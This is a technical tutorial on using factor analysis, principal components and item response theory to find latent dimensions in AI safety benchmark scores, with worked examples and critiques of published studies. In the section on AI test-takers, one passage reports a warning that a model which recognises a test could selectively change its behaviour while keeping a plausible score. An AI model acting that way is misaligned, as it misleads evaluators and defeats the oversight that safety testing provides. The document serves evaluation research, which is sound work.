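# Finding latent dimensions in AI safety evaluation results with factor analysis and item response theory

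## What it means to find dimensions in safety scores

Factor analysis and item response theory are statistical methods that psychologists developed for human tests. Both use people's scores or answers to infer a small number of underlying traits that could explain them. Researchers now apply these methods to AI models, and in 2026 several groups used them on safety benchmarks. A safety benchmark is a fixed set of prompts with a rule for scoring the replies. Depending on the benchmark, a model earns points for behavior such as refusing dangerous requests, answering harmless ones, or telling the truth.

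A company choosing a model to buy, a laboratory deciding whether to release one, or a regulator reviewing one may have a dozen safety scores for each candidate. Those scores may measure twelve different things, or only two or three if most of the tests measure the same things under different names. Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) observe in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* that such scores shape pre-deployment evaluations, procurement guidelines and model cards (the documents developers publish about their models), but few people check what the scores measure.

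A single average safety score can hide a model's weakness in one domain. *Policy-Grounded Safety Evaluation of 20 Large Language Models* (2025) tested the models in ten safety domains and found overall rates of safe answers from 52.4% to 86.2%. The six best models all averaged above 83%, yet none of them gave mostly safe answers in the domain of privacy and impersonation. The ten domain scores reveal that weakness, but people chose the domains, so the models do not necessarily differ in ten distinct ways.

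### The table of scores

The analysis starts with a table that has one row for each AI model and one column for each test. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) built a large table covering 192 models and eight benchmarks. The test scores come from a more detailed table with one column for each prompt or task, which psychologists call an item. The eight benchmarks contain 5,255 items. The models in the rows form the model sample, and any conclusions an analyst draws from the table apply first to that sample.

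The invented table below is small enough to read by eye. All scores are percentages, and higher is better in every column.

| Model | Refusal test 1 | Refusal test 2 | Harmless requests answered | Truthful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 85 | 60 | 58 |
| B | 80 | 88 | 70 | 70 |
| C | 70 | 70 | 75 | 48 |
| D | 60 | 65 | 85 | 66 |
| E | 50 | 52 | 80 | 50 |
| F | 40 | 48 | 92 | 68 |

Models that do well on refusal test 1 also do well on refusal test 2. The usual measure of this relationship is correlation, which runs from −1 (one score falls in step as the other rises) through 0 (no straight-line relation) to 1 (the two rise in step). Across these six models, the two refusal tests correlate at 0.97. Refusal test 1 and the harmless-request test correlate at −0.94, because models that refuse dangerous requests more often also tend to refuse harmless ones more often, which is called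 over-refusal. Truthfulness scores have almost no correlation with refusal test 1 (−0.05).

Columns that correlate may share a latent dimension: an unobserved axis along which the models differ, which the analyst infers from the scores. Here a single axis, readiness to refuse, would account for most of what happens in the first three columns, and truthfulness would need an axis of its own. So there are four scores and roughly two dimensions. The strength and sign of the link between a test and a dimension is the test's loading. On readiness to refuse, both refusal tests have large positive loadings, the harmless-request test has a large negative one, and the truthfulness test has almost none. (Such a dimension may be a component, which is a weighted sum of the observed scores, or a factor, which is an unobserved variable that supposedly produces their correlations.)

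Real scores can look like this. In the data of Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, models' estimated standing on HarmBench and on SORRY-Bench, two collections of harmful requests, correlates at 0.89. Each correlates at between −0.67 and −0.77 with OR-Bench-Hard, where models score higher for answering harmless requests that look harmful. Averaging a refusal test with a harmless-request test can cancel out the difference a buyer cares about. In the invented table, the mean of refusal test 1 and the harmless-request test is 75 for model A and 72.5 for model D, although A refuses far more requests of both kinds.

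Scores on two benchmarks can also correlate for reasons other than a shared trait. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) collected the scores of 53 models on 56 capability and safety benchmarks and tried to predict how strongly each pair of benchmarks would correlate. A shared scoring format (multiple choice, exact match, or a free reply graded by another language model) predicted the correlation better than a shared subject did, with coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138 respectively. A multiple-choice refusal test ranked the models more like other multiple-choice tests than like free-response refusal tests. So a dimension that looks like a trait of the models may partly reflect how the benchmarks are scored.

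### Categories, wording and responses

Analysts can divide safety into dimensions using an expert-written taxonomy, clusters of similarly worded prompts, or patterns in models' responses.

Expert taxonomies are the most familiar way to divide up AI safety. AILuminate, a benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, has twelve hazard categories, the BeaverTails dataset has fourteen, and HarmBench sorts its prompts into seven by content. The counts differ partly because safety categories are open to dispute. *Between Rigor and Reality* (2026) says that safety benchmarks evaluate "inherently normative, context-dependent constructs", and *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) adds that many of the harms exist only in relation to competing values and interests. A taxonomy still makes it easier to notice that a test suite has no prompts about, say, privacy. But experts can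 write one without looking at any model's answers.

When researchers analyze models' answers, a benchmark's separate categories of harm sometimes turn out to measure mostly the same thing. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) reports a factor analysis of responses to MultiJail, a multilingual set of harmful prompts. Models that refused one kind of harm tended to refuse the others, and one dimension dominated, with an eigenvalue ratio of 7.37 (an eigenvalue measures how much variation a dimension accounts for). The paper infers that models refuse different harms through a shared mechanism, and it cites separate work on models' internals in support. Correlations across models cannot establish this alone, because if some developers train hard against every category and others train hard against none, refusals will correlate across models even if each model handles each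 harm separately.

Safety benchmarks with the same label may also fall on different dimensions. Desai and colleagues grouped benchmarks by the concept each is meant to measure, and found that those with the same safety label, such as refusal or bias, often ranked models quite differently, with correlations near zero or negative. Accuracy on the BBQ benchmark, a widely reported bias score, correlated more closely with reasoning tests than with other bias tests. Desai and colleagues do not treat the weak correlations as proof that the tests are bad, since a concept such as bias may have several parts.

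In *Surfacing Semantic Orthogonality Across Model Safety Benchmarks*, Bennion, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) analyzed the wording of prompts. They pooled prompts from five open safety datasets: AEGIS 2.0, WildGuardMix, BeaverTails, GretelAI and AILuminate. They calculated that they needed 1,635 prompts from each. MiniLM, a small language model, converted each prompt into a list of numbers, with similar lists for prompts with similar meanings. The UMAP algorithm then reduced each list to a point on a two-dimensional map, and k-means, a standard clustering method, divided the points into groups.

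They judged the groups by silhouette score, which compares a prompt's distance from its own group with its distance from the nearest other group. A score of 1 means clean separation and 0 means that the groups overlap. Their score was 0.470, so the groups were visible but far from cleanly separated. One criterion for the number of groups indicated five and another indicated six. They chose six, partly because they expected a higher number based on an existing taxonomy. GPT-4 then named the groups from a few sample prompts, picking labels from the AEGIS 2.0 category list. The labels included hate, self-harm, illegal weapons, private information and criminal planning.

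The map shows gaps in coverage, which helps anyone assembling a test suite. GretelAI concentrates on privacy and WildGuardMix on self-harm. The map is weaker evidence about what kinds of harm exist, because the groups' names came from an expert taxonomy and differences in prompt length blur the groups. The median prompt was between 55 and 136 characters long in three of the datasets and more than 700 in GretelAI and WildGuardMix. More importantly here, the study analyzed only prompts, not models' answers, so its data has no rows for models.

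Without those rows, neither a taxonomy nor a map of wording can show that models differ along an axis. A request for help with a weapon and a request for help with self-harm use different words and belong in different categories, but if every model that refuses one also refuses the other, they measure the same difference between models. Similar wording can also be misleading. "How do I kill a Python process" resembles a question about killing a person, but a model should refuse only the question about the person. A test can also become saturated, meaning that nearly every model passes nearly every item, so it no longer separates models, however distinct its subject. Stewart and colleagues found this in three of the four datasets of harmful requests they examined in HELM Safety, a public leaderboard, where mean pass rates were between 0.92 and 0.94.

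Patterns in responses reveal such differences, but the resulting dimensions have no names. Stewart and colleagues therefore distinguish constructs from latent dimensions. A construct is the attribute a tester intends to measure, such as the tendency to refuse harmful requests, and a latent dimension is the statistical axis an analyst estimates from the data to represent it. Someone has to name the axis based on which tests load on it, and the name may be wrong even if the calculations are correct.

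### From school marks to single items

The English psychologist Charles Spearman reasoned this way in 1904. His paper *General Intelligence* reported tests of 123 people, including the 24 oldest children at a Berkshire village school. He tested these children individually on how finely they could distinguish musical tones, shades of grey and weights, and compared the results with estimates of their intelligence. At a preparatory school, where he could use examination results, the boys' pitch discrimination correlated at 0.66 with their standing in Classics and at 0.45 with their standing in mathematics. Spearman concluded that all such performances shared one general ability, and that each also involved something specific to it. Psychologists came to call the shared ability the general factor, or *g*.

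In *The Vectors of Mind*, Thurstone (1934) left the number of factors open and treated Spearman's method as the special case in which all the tests share a single factor. In one of his studies, 1,300 people each thought of someone they knew well and underlined the adjectives in a list that they would use to describe that person. Five factors were enough to account for the correlations among sixty adjectives. In another data set, nine mental tests fell into a verbal group and a group of practical tasks such as mazes and puzzles.

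Thurstone acknowledged that the factors found depend heavily on the analyst's choices. An analyst can build several batteries of tests, each with a single factor, then combine a few tests from each and find that the new battery needs more than one factor. He thought statistics could not settle which of the original factors was the general one. Similarly, someone who assembles a safety suite from five refusal tests and one truthfulness test should expect a dominant refusal factor, and its dominance would reflect the choice of tests as much as the models. Thurstone also pointed out that correlations determine where the tests lie relative to each other but not where the axes go. An analyst may therefore turn the axes to make the loadings easier to read, which is called rotation, without changing how the tests cluster.

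Spearman and Thurstone mostly compared whole tests or ratings. Later psychometricians, including Allan Birnbaum in 1968 and Frederic Lord in 1980, analyzed individual items. Their approach, item response theory, estimates each test-taker's level, each item's difficulty, and how sharply the item separates test-takers just below that difficulty from those just above it (its discrimination). The makers of the GRE and GMAT admission tests rely on it, according to the blog post that accompanies *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*. If models do well on one group of prompts and badly on another, the groups may measure different things, or the same thing at different levels of difficulty. Distinguishing these possibilities requires estimates for the individual items, not just category averages.

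Researchers resumed the old argument about whether one factor or several explain test scores when they began studying language models, at first over capabilities. Ilić and Gignac (2024) emphasised a dominant general-ability factor. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) used scores for 60 models on 44 tasks and split broad dimensions such as "reasoning" into several narrower skills.

### When the test-takers are AI models

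Human test data usually cover thousands of people. The AI tables have far fewer test-takers and many more items. Stewart and colleagues had 81 models and 398 usable items from HarmBench. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues had 192 models, which is still closer to Spearman's 123 people than to the number who take a modern examination. The 398 items form 79,003 pairs, and with only 81 models, some pairs will correlate strongly by chance. Analysts therefore compare their dimensions with what random data of the same size would produce.

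The models are also related to one another. A developer may release several sizes and versions of roughly the same system, other developers may build on its published weights, and many models train on overlapping text. In an extreme case, if a table of fifty rows contains only two distinct models, each copied 25 times, any two tests on which those models differ will correlate at exactly 1 or −1, and the fifty rows will hold no more information than two. Real samples are less extreme, but Desai and colleagues thought the problem serious enough to resample whole families of models (their 53 models belong to 31 families) instead of single models when estimating the uncertainty of their correlations.

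There is also no settled population of AI models to sample from. A psychologist can at least try to sample ten-year-olds in Berkshire, but a list of AI models reflects which ones were available and affordable at the time. Stewart and colleagues therefore restrict their findings to the models on one release of the HELM Safety leaderboard.

Effort is a problem in both human testing and AI evaluation. Spearman complained that once the teachers had left the room, some of the boys he tested were zealous and others visibly indifferent. A language model does not get bored in that way, but Fonseca Rivera and colleagues warn that a model that recognises a test could selectively change its behaviour and still get a plausible total score.

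## Preparing the table of models and scores

Most mistakes made while filling in the table of models and scores can't be seen in the finished numbers, and they will look like differences between models in the later analysis.

### The direction of each score

A model that refuses more readily scores higher on refusal tests but lower on harmless-request tests, so averaging the two can give very different models the same score. For example, a model that refuses 95% of harmful requests and answers 40% of harmless ones averages 67.5%, as does a model that refuses 70% and answers 65%.

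Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out faint signals, separates two quantities that the average mixes together. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, apply it to refusals. Let H be the share of harmful requests a model refuses and F the share of harmless requests it refuses. The function z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, so that z(50%) is 0 and z(95%) is 1.64. Then:

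d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

A higher d′ means the model is better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. A lower c means it refuses more readily, whatever the request. P has a d′ of 1.39 and a c of −0.95, while Q has a d′ of 0.91 and a c of −0.07. So P is somewhat better at telling the requests apart and refuses much more readily, but their shared average of 67.5 doesn't show either difference.

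Reversing a column changes the sign of its correlations but not their size. An analyst who forgets to reverse OR-Bench-Hard, where answering earns a higher score, will still find the refusal dimension, with a negative loading on that test. The mistake matters when the analyst averages the columns. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that reversing this one benchmark made their overall average much easier to estimate from a few items. Reversing cannot fix a column that mixes the two directions. XSTest contains harmless prompts that look dangerous and unsafe prompts that resemble them. If the table records only the share of all XSTest prompts that a model handled correctly, the two directions partly cancel within the column, so the analyst needs H and F separately.

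The system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before the user's request) also shifts these scores. Gupta and Tanwisuth sent 13 models the same requests under system prompts with different priorities. The average c was 0.302 under prompts that put refusal first and 0.553 under prompts that put answering first, and c was lower with refusal first for all 13 models. The effects on d′ were smaller and varied from model to model. The three proprietary models received only 28 to 30 requests each, so their individual figures are rough. If half the rows in a table come from models tested under a cautious system prompt, any "readiness to refuse" dimension will partly reflect that prompt.

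### Columns without spread

The correlation between two columns is their covariance divided by the product of their standard deviations. If every model scores 100 on a test, that test's column has a standard deviation of zero, so its correlation with any other column is undefined.

A nearly saturated column is more misleading than a fully saturated one, because the software still returns a correlation. Suppose models A to F from the invented table in the previous section take another test, on which five score 100 and one scores 94. If F, which had the lowest score on refusal test 1, scores 94, the new test correlates with refusal test 1 at 0.65. If A, which had the highest, scores 94 instead, the correlation is −0.65. Whether the two tests appear to agree therefore depends on one model's failures on a handful of prompts. The saturated test may still be worth running, since a buyer wants to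 know that every candidate refuses those requests, but it can't help locate a dimension.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues removed unanswered items and every item on which all their models had the same result, reducing the set from 5,255 items to 5,067. When they later cut the sample to 134 models, another 12 items no longer varied, so whether an item is informative depends on which models are in the sample.

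### Turning replies into marks

A model's text reply has to be converted into a pass or a fail, using string matching, a classifier or a language-model judge. String matching searches for stock phrases such as "I can't help with that". It takes little compute and always gives the same result for the same text, but *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) rejects such rules because they mishandle soft refusals, partial help and warnings followed by compliance. A classifier is a program trained to label replies, while a language-model judge is a general-purpose model that grades them against written instructions.

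The eight benchmarks in the study by Fonseca Rivera and colleagues use several scoring methods. AdvBench and Health-ORSC use string matching, Do-Not-Answer uses a classifier, and HarmBench and OR-Bench-Hard use language-model judges. TruthfulQA uses BLEURT-20, a program that rates how similar a reply is to reference answers. If string matching produces the same kinds of errors on AdvBench and Health-ORSC, those errors can make the two columns correlate.

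The researchers also sent the same items to the same endpoints more than once (an endpoint is a model as a provider serves it under a given name). Repeat runs gave an endpoint different verdicts on a median of 2.8% of items on Do-Not-Answer, which used a classifier, and 25% on TruthfulQA, which used a similarity judge. The two figures come from different benchmarks, so the judge may not explain the whole gap. But a similarity judge passes a reply if its rating clears a threshold, so the verdict on a reply near the threshold can flip when the model changes a few words.

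Much of this noise cancels in a total score, but not in an analysis of single answers. If 25% of TruthfulQA's 817 items change between two runs, and they change independently, chance moves the total score by a standard deviation of about 1.2 percentage points. If 2.8% of Do-Not-Answer's 802 items change, the standard deviation is about 0.4 points.

A model's responses to the same prompt also vary between runs. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) tested four models of 7 to 12 billion parameters on the same prompts, using several random seeds and temperatures (the temperature controls how random the choice of words is). Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of prompts drew a refusal in some runs but not in others. A single run matched the verdict from many runs 98.7% of the time at temperature 0 and 90.3% at temperature 1.

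When two judges score the same replies and most replies get the same label, raw agreement can overstate how well the judges agree. In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026), Claude and GPT-4o agreed on 95.2% of 250 replies when asked whether each contained usable harmful content. But Claude called only 21 replies unsafe and GPT-4o only 19. Two judges who assigned labels at random at those rates would agree about 85% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement above chance by the maximum possible agreement above chance: (0.952 − 0.853) / (1 − 0.853) = 0.67. The counts also imply that the judges agreed on only 14 of the 26 replies that at least one of them called unsafe. This overlap matters more than raw agreement for comparing models, because the unsafe replies are the ones that separate them.

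Disagreement of this kind may be random and add noise, but some of it arises because judges apply different standards. Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, had six language models judge replies written by GPT-4o-Mini. Claude Haiku 4.5 marked most replies that gave advice in regulated fields such as finance as unsafe, on the grounds that a language model should not give such advice. The other judges were more lenient. Adding prompts will not average out this difference, and if a test suite switched judges halfway through, its scores would contain a dimension produced by the change of judge.

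*Safeguarding LLMs via Model-Agnostic Latent Safety Signals from Dark Knowledge* (2026) reports that changing the judge had little effect on the overall compliance rate in absolute terms. Three alternative judges agreed with the main judge on 85% to 91% of compliance labels, but using them instead changed the measured rate by at most 0.65 percentage points. Because the rate was only 2% to 3%, the change was not small in relative terms.

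Analysts can increase agreement between judges by using fewer categories. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* had two judges sort replies into three categories, then reduced these to safe and unsafe because the judges agreed substantially more often on borderline replies with two categories. However, models that differ only in their mix of the merged categories then look identical.

### Missing and invalid answers

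Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested 192 models, but 23 lacked results on at least one benchmark. For another 35, a judge failed to return a valid score on at least one item. The factor analysis therefore used the remaining 134 models, or 70% of the original sample. Requiring complete data can exclude many models when there are thousands of items. If a judge failed at random on one in every 10,000 replies, about 40% of models would be missing a score on at least one of 5,067 items.

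The gaps were uneven across developers. The first cut removed three of Anthropic's six models and both of Inflection's, but only one of Z.ai's twelve. If a developer trains its models to refuse in an unusual pattern, removing half of them changes the correlations, and the table no longer represents the models the researchers set out to study.

An analyst can keep the incomplete rows by computing each correlation from whichever models have both scores, although each correlation then describes a slightly different sample. Item response theory can also estimate a model's level from only the items it answered. Both methods work best when the reason an answer is missing is unrelated to what the answer would have been. If a provider's filter blocks the most dangerous prompts before they reach the model, the missing items are the ones where the model's behavior matters most.

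A related problem is whether to count invalid answers as failures or leave them out. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (Berriche, Shalby and colleagues, 2026) gives an extreme case from CTI-RCM, a test in which models match software vulnerabilities to categories in a standard list. The scoring program could read only two of Gemma-4's 1,000 answers, and both were right. The benchmark's own rule ignores unreadable answers, so Gemma-4 scored 100%. Counting them as wrong gives 0.2%. Neither score is close to the 70.9% that Gemma-4 got when the researchers standardised how the test was run and scored.

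Different scores for the same model can be calculated from different sets of replies. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026), a Chinese safety benchmark, includes disputed replies in its refusal rates but excludes them from its rate of safe answers.

A row may also stop describing the model it is named after. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that one endpoint, whose name had not changed, gave different results on 33.6% of TruthfulQA items than it had two months earlier. Ordinary resampling would explain a difference on 2.0%.

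### How noise weakens correlations

The reliability of a test is the share of the variance in its scores that comes from real differences between the models, with noise making up the rest. A test with no noise has a reliability of 1. Random noise in either of two tests pulls the correlation between them towards zero, an effect known as attenuation, and Spearman worked out by how much in 1904:

observed r = true r × √(reliability 1 × reliability 2)

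Suppose two traits truly correlate at 0.60, and the tests for them have reliabilities of 0.96 and 0.70. Measurement error multiplies the correlation by the square root of the product of the reliabilities, √0.672 = 0.82, so the observed correlation is 0.49. A factor analysis will then give the noisier test a smaller loading, which is easy to misread as evidence that it measures something else. Dividing the observed correlation by 0.82 recovers the 0.60, provided the reliabilities are right. If the analyst has underestimated them, the corrected correlation can exceed 1.

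A test's reliability depends on the models as much as on the test. If the test's noise has a standard deviation of 3 points, its reliability is 225 / (225 + 9), or 0.96, among models whose true scores have a standard deviation of 15 points. Among models that are more alike, whose true scores have a standard deviation of 4.6 points, it drops to 0.70. So a correlation may shrink when an analyst moves from a mixed sample to a group of frontier models, even if the relationship between the underlying traits is the same.

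Independent measurement errors pull the correlations between benchmarks towards zero, which hides shared structure. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues argue that measurement error therefore makes their results conservative, but correlated errors can have the opposite effect. For example, a judge that misreads one model's style of refusal on several benchmarks can push the correlations between them up.

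### Pearson or rank correlation

Pearson correlation, the usual kind, uses the distances between scores, while rank correlation uses only their order. The difference matters most when one model's scores are far from the others'.

| Model | Test X | Test Y |
|---|---|---|
| G | 90 | 93 |
| H | 91 | 92 |
| I | 92 | 91 |
| J | 93 | 90 |
| K | 94 | 94 |
| L | 40 | 45 |

Among the first five of these invented models, the Pearson and rank correlations between the two tests are both exactly 0. Adding L, which does badly on both tests, raises the Pearson correlation to more than 0.99 but the rank correlation to only 0.43. An analyst who saw only the Pearson correlation would conclude that X and Y measure the same thing.

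Ranks have a weakness too, because they treat a half-point gap the same as a fifty-point gap. On SecBench, one of the benchmarks that Berriche and colleagues examined, Sonnet 4.6, Qwen3.6 and GPT-5.4 scored 89.7, 89.1 and 87.7. Their 95% intervals overlapped, so a different set of questions could easily have changed their order. Where the two methods disagree, the first step is to plot the scores and look for a model like L.

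### An audit of cybersecurity benchmarks

A September 2026 audit by Berriche and colleagues measured how much such choices matter. They took eight cybersecurity benchmarks, with 23 tasks and 48,662 questions, and ran them on ten models: two proprietary, four general open-weight and four specialised in cybersecurity. The benchmarks test knowledge and analysis, not refusal. The researchers think mechanical failures such as broken answer extraction may also occur in other fields, but they didn't test this.

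They treated a score as the output of a pipeline made up of the questions, the prompt, the settings for generating replies, the scoring rule and the final averaging. For each benchmark, they rebuilt the original pipeline from its documentation and code, then changed one setting at a time where they could. Some changes only required rescoring stored replies, while others required new replies. The original pipelines were difficult to reconstruct because the documentation left out or contradicted 44 of the 72 settings they checked.

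Some scores changed by 80 to 86 percentage points depending on how the test was run or scored. RedSage-Bench cuts off a model's reply at the first line break, and Qwen3.6 produced one while still reasoning, before it had given an answer. It scored 0%, then 85.9% once the researchers let it finish. SecEval limited replies to five tokens (short chunks of text), below the minimum limit accepted by the service hosting GPT-5.4. Every request failed, but GPT-5.4 still scored 0.3% because the scoring program found matching letters in the error messages. With a limit of 16 tokens, it scored 81.4%. Primus-Merged, one of the specialised models, scored 0.3% or 80.0% on the same stored RedSage-Bench replies, depending on whether the whole reply or only its beginning had to match the answer.

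Errors like these would badly distort a correlation matrix, because each gives one model a score far from its true value in one column, as with L in the table above.

The researchers then ran every benchmark through one standardised pipeline. Nine of the ten models moved at least three places in the ranking on at least one benchmark. The rank correlation between the original and standardised orders was −0.47 for MMLU-CS, 0.03 for SecEval, and between 0.42 and 0.73 for the other six. When the researchers resampled the questions 5,000 times, each large move kept its direction in at least 97.7% of the samples. They acknowledge that several of their choices have defensible alternatives, so other orders could also be justified. Their choice of judge mattered little, since a second language model agreed with the first on 99.6% of verdicts. This was far higher than the agreement between the safety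 judges, probably because most of the questions were multiple choice.

Berriche and colleagues also ran a principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of columns that captures the most variance. The first component explained 95.25% of the variance, and they concluded that most of the tasks separate stronger from weaker models along a single axis.

The calculation they describe doesn't support that conclusion. They standardised the columns of a table with 23 rows and 10 columns, so the columns must be the ten models. The analysis then measures whether tasks hard for one model are also hard for the others, which they plainly are. Under the standardised pipeline, all ten models scored above 85% on CyberMetric and below 9% on CTI-Bench's attack-technique task. Models with such similar profiles will correlate strongly even if every task ranks them differently.

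The published scores suggest that the models rank differently on different tasks. Across the ten models, CTI-RCM correlates at 0.52 with MMLU-CS and at −0.07 with a set of true-or-false questions about known vulnerabilities. If the tasks had been the columns, each would have contributed one unit of variance, and a component explaining 95.25% of the total would have left only 1.09 units for all other differences among the 23 tasks. CTI-RCM and the true-or-false questions alone would account for nearly all of that remainder.

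Ten models are enough to show that pipelines matter, because each model is compared with itself, but they are too few to determine how many dimensions lie behind 23 tasks. A table with ten rows yields at most nine components, however many tasks it includes, and a correlation of 0.52 from ten independent models has a 95% interval from about −0.16 to 0.87. These ten models also aren't independent, since one is Llama-3.3 and three of the specialised models derive from Llama. We therefore can't conclude from the low correlations that the tasks measure separate skills, or from the 95.25% that they measure a single skill.

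## Extracting components and factors from benchmark scores

Principal component analysis (PCA) and factor analysis both start from the correlations between tests. Both can be worked through by hand with four invented tests. Refusal tests 1 and 2 contain harmful requests, and their scores correlate at 0.8. The third test gives a model credit for answering harmless requests, and its scores correlate at −0.7 with those of each refusal test. The fourth measures truthfulness and is uncorrelated with the other three.

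### Principal components

The analyst first standardises each column by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. If the models average 70 on a test with a standard deviation of 15, a score of 85 becomes +1. Every column then has a variance of 1, so a test can't dominate just because its scores are widely spread. The correlation between two tests is the average product of their standardised scores, and the correlations form the matrix R:

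| | Refusal 1 | Refusal 2 | Harmless | Truthful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal 1 | 1 | 0.8 | −0.7 | 0 |
| Refusal 2 | 0.8 | 1 | −0.7 | 0 |
| Harmless | −0.7 | −0.7 | 1 | 0 |
| Truthful | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

PCA gives each test a weight and adds up the weighted scores. It looks for the weights that make this sum vary as much as possible across models, with the squares of the weights adding up to 1 (otherwise larger weights would always win). Those weights, written as a list v, satisfy

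Rv = λv

Multiplying the matrix by v only scales v by a number λ, the eigenvalue, which is also the variance of the weighted sum. A four-test matrix has four such solutions, and the resulting weighted sums are uncorrelated.

Two of the solutions are easy to see here. Truthfulness correlates with nothing else, so it forms a component by itself, with an eigenvalue of 1. The difference between the two refusal tests (weights 0.71 and −0.71) has a variance of 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. The other two solutions give both refusal tests the same weight a and the harmless-request test a weight b. The first and third rows of the matrix then give

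1.8a − 0.7b = λa

−1.4a + b = λb

Eliminating a and b leaves λ² − 2.8λ + 0.82 = 0, so λ is 2.47 or 0.33.

| Component | Eigenvalue | Share of variance | Weights, in the order of the matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readiness to refuse | 2.47 | 62% | 0.59, 0.59, −0.56, 0 |
| Truthfulness | 1.00 | 25% | 0, 0, 0, 1 |
| Telling requests apart | 0.33 | 8% | 0.40, 0.40, 0.83, 0 |
| Difference between refusal tests | 0.20 | 5% | 0.71, −0.71, 0, 0 |

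The eigenvalues add up to 4 because each of the four standardised tests contributes one unit of variance. Multiplying a component's weights by the square root of its eigenvalue gives its loadings, which are the correlations between the tests and the component. The loadings on the readiness-to-refuse component are 0.92, 0.92 and −0.88.

The component with an eigenvalue of 0.33 is worth examining before discarding it. A model scores high on it by refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones, so it resembles d′ from the previous section. A buyer may care about that more than anything else in the table, but the component explains only 8% of the variance. PCA ranks components by how much the models differ along them, which is a poor guide to how much the differences matter.

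### The common factor model

A component is a sum of the scores the analyst already has. Factor analysis instead assumes that unobserved variables produced the scores, along with something peculiar to each test:

standardised score = loadings × factors + unique part

The unique part contains both noise and any real ability or tendency that only this test picks up. If the unique parts are uncorrelated with each other and with the factors, the equation implies a particular correlation matrix:

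R = ΛΦΛᵀ + Ψ

Λ is the table of loadings, with one row per test and one column per factor, and Λᵀ is the same table with rows and columns swapped. Φ holds the correlations between factors, and Ψ holds the variances of the unique parts.

With a single factor, the correlation between two tests is just the product of their loadings. For the two refusal tests and the harmless-request test, with loadings l₁, l₂ and l₃:

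l₁l₂ = 0.8, l₁l₃ = −0.7, l₂l₃ = −0.7

Multiplying the first two equations and dividing by the third gives l₁² = 0.8. So l₁ and l₂ are both 0.89, and l₃ is −0.7 / 0.89 = −0.78. The factor accounts for 80% of the variance in each refusal test and 61% in the harmless-request test, and the rest is unique variance. Truthfulness has a loading of 0, so all of its variance is unique.

The factor loadings are smaller than the component loadings of 0.92, 0.92 and −0.88 because the component is fitted to all of each test's variance, including the part unique to that test. The component loadings therefore overstate how closely the tests are related. For a refusal test and the harmless-request test, they multiply to −0.81, while the observed correlation is −0.70, which the factor loadings reproduce exactly.

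The gap between component loadings and factor loadings shrinks as more tests share a factor. If every pair of tests correlates at 0.64, the factor loadings are 0.80 however many tests there are. The component loadings are 0.87 with three tests and 0.81 with thirty.

An exact fit to three tests is weak evidence for a single factor, since the three loadings had only three correlations to match. The fit would still have failed if the harmless-request test had correlated positively with one refusal test and negatively with the other. Four tests sharing one factor have six correlations and four loadings, so the data can contradict the factor model. Software then looks for the loadings that come closest to matching the correlations. The minimum-residual method, which Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used, minimises the differences between the observed correlations and those implied by the loadings.

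PCA gives each model an exact position, so it suits an analyst who wants to compress a table, plot the models or build an index from a fixed set of tests. Factor analysis suits an analyst who thinks several imperfect tests measure the same trait and wants to know how well each one measures it, but the method can only estimate a model's position on the factor. In the example, the best estimate from the three tests would correlate at 0.95 with the factor, and fewer or noisier tests would lower the correlation.

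### Deciding how many dimensions to keep

The oldest shortcut is to keep every component with an eigenvalue above 1, which means it explains more variance than one test's standardised scores. *A Comparison of Ten Methods for Determining the Number of Factors* (Pearson, Mundfrom and Piccone, 2013) traces the rule to Guttman's 1954 proof that the number of eigenvalues above 1 is a lower bound on the number of factors, provided the correlations contain no sampling error. Kaiser proposed using the rule on real samples anyway in 1960, and it became the usual choice in applied research.

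A test that correlates with no other test, such as the truthfulness test, has an eigenvalue of exactly 1, so whether the analyst keeps it depends on sampling error. Among 100 models, truthfulness could easily correlate by chance at 0.1 with refusal test 1 and at 0 with the others. Its eigenvalue would then be 1.006 and the analyst would keep it. If it instead correlated at 0.1 with both refusal tests and −0.1 with the harmless-request test, its eigenvalue would fall to 0.98 and the analyst would drop it.

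Cattell's scree plot, from 1966, shows the eigenvalues in descending order. The analyst looks for the point after which they fall along a roughly straight, shallow line, and keeps the components before it. In the example, the drops between successive eigenvalues are 1.47, 0.67 and 0.13. One analyst might keep two components because the line flattens after the second, while another might keep only the first because its eigenvalue is much larger than the rest.

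Parallel analysis, which Horn introduced in 1965, replaces that judgement with a comparison against random data:

1. Calculate the eigenvalues of the real correlation matrix.
2. Create a random table with the same number of models and tests. The analyst can fill it with random normal numbers or shuffle each real column separately, which keeps each test's scores but breaks the links between tests.
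3. Calculate the random table's eigenvalues, and repeat with many random tables.
4. Compare the largest real eigenvalue with the largest random ones, the second-largest with the second-largest, and so on.
5. Keep dimensions until one fails to exceed its random counterparts.

Horn compared each eigenvalue with the average from random data, but analysts now often use the stricter 95th percentile. With four tests, the second-largest random eigenvalue is usually a little above 1, so truthfulness is dropped and only readiness to refuse is kept. This doesn't make truthfulness less real, because parallel analysis detects variance that tests share, and one test can't provide evidence of that.

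The procedure above extracts components. To extract factors, the analyst first replaces the 1s on the diagonal of the correlation matrix with estimates of how much variance each test shares with the others. One common estimate is the squared multiple correlation, the share of a test's variance that the other tests can predict. In the example, it is 0.68 for each refusal test, 0.54 for the harmless-request test and 0 for truthfulness. The eigenvalues become 2.11, 0, −0.08 and −0.12. The 0 belongs to truthfulness, which is therefore no longer a borderline case.

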